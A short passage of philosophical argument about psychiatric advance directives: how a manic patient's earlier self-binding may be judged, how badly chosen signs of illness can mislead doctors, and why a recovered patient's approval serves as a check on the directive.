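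The supporters' reason also applies to the smoker and to Ulysses, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that the manic patient is a different person. She may dispute it and insist that she is finally seeing clearly. Her doctors then have to judge whether she is ill or has changed her mind, and a badly chosen sign of illness will mislead them. For example, a woman who has hardly slept for three nights may have a new baby. A directive, like any other form of binding, can therefore also overrule a good decision.

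A patient who recovers can help settle the question. Her approval of the treatment is better evidence than Deborah's love for her child would be, because she already held the same values when she wrote the directive, before the treatment. If she disapproves, she can change the list of signs or withdraw the directive before the next episode. The Russian's wife had no such check, because if she had asked her husband whether he was glad she had refused, only the older man could have answered.
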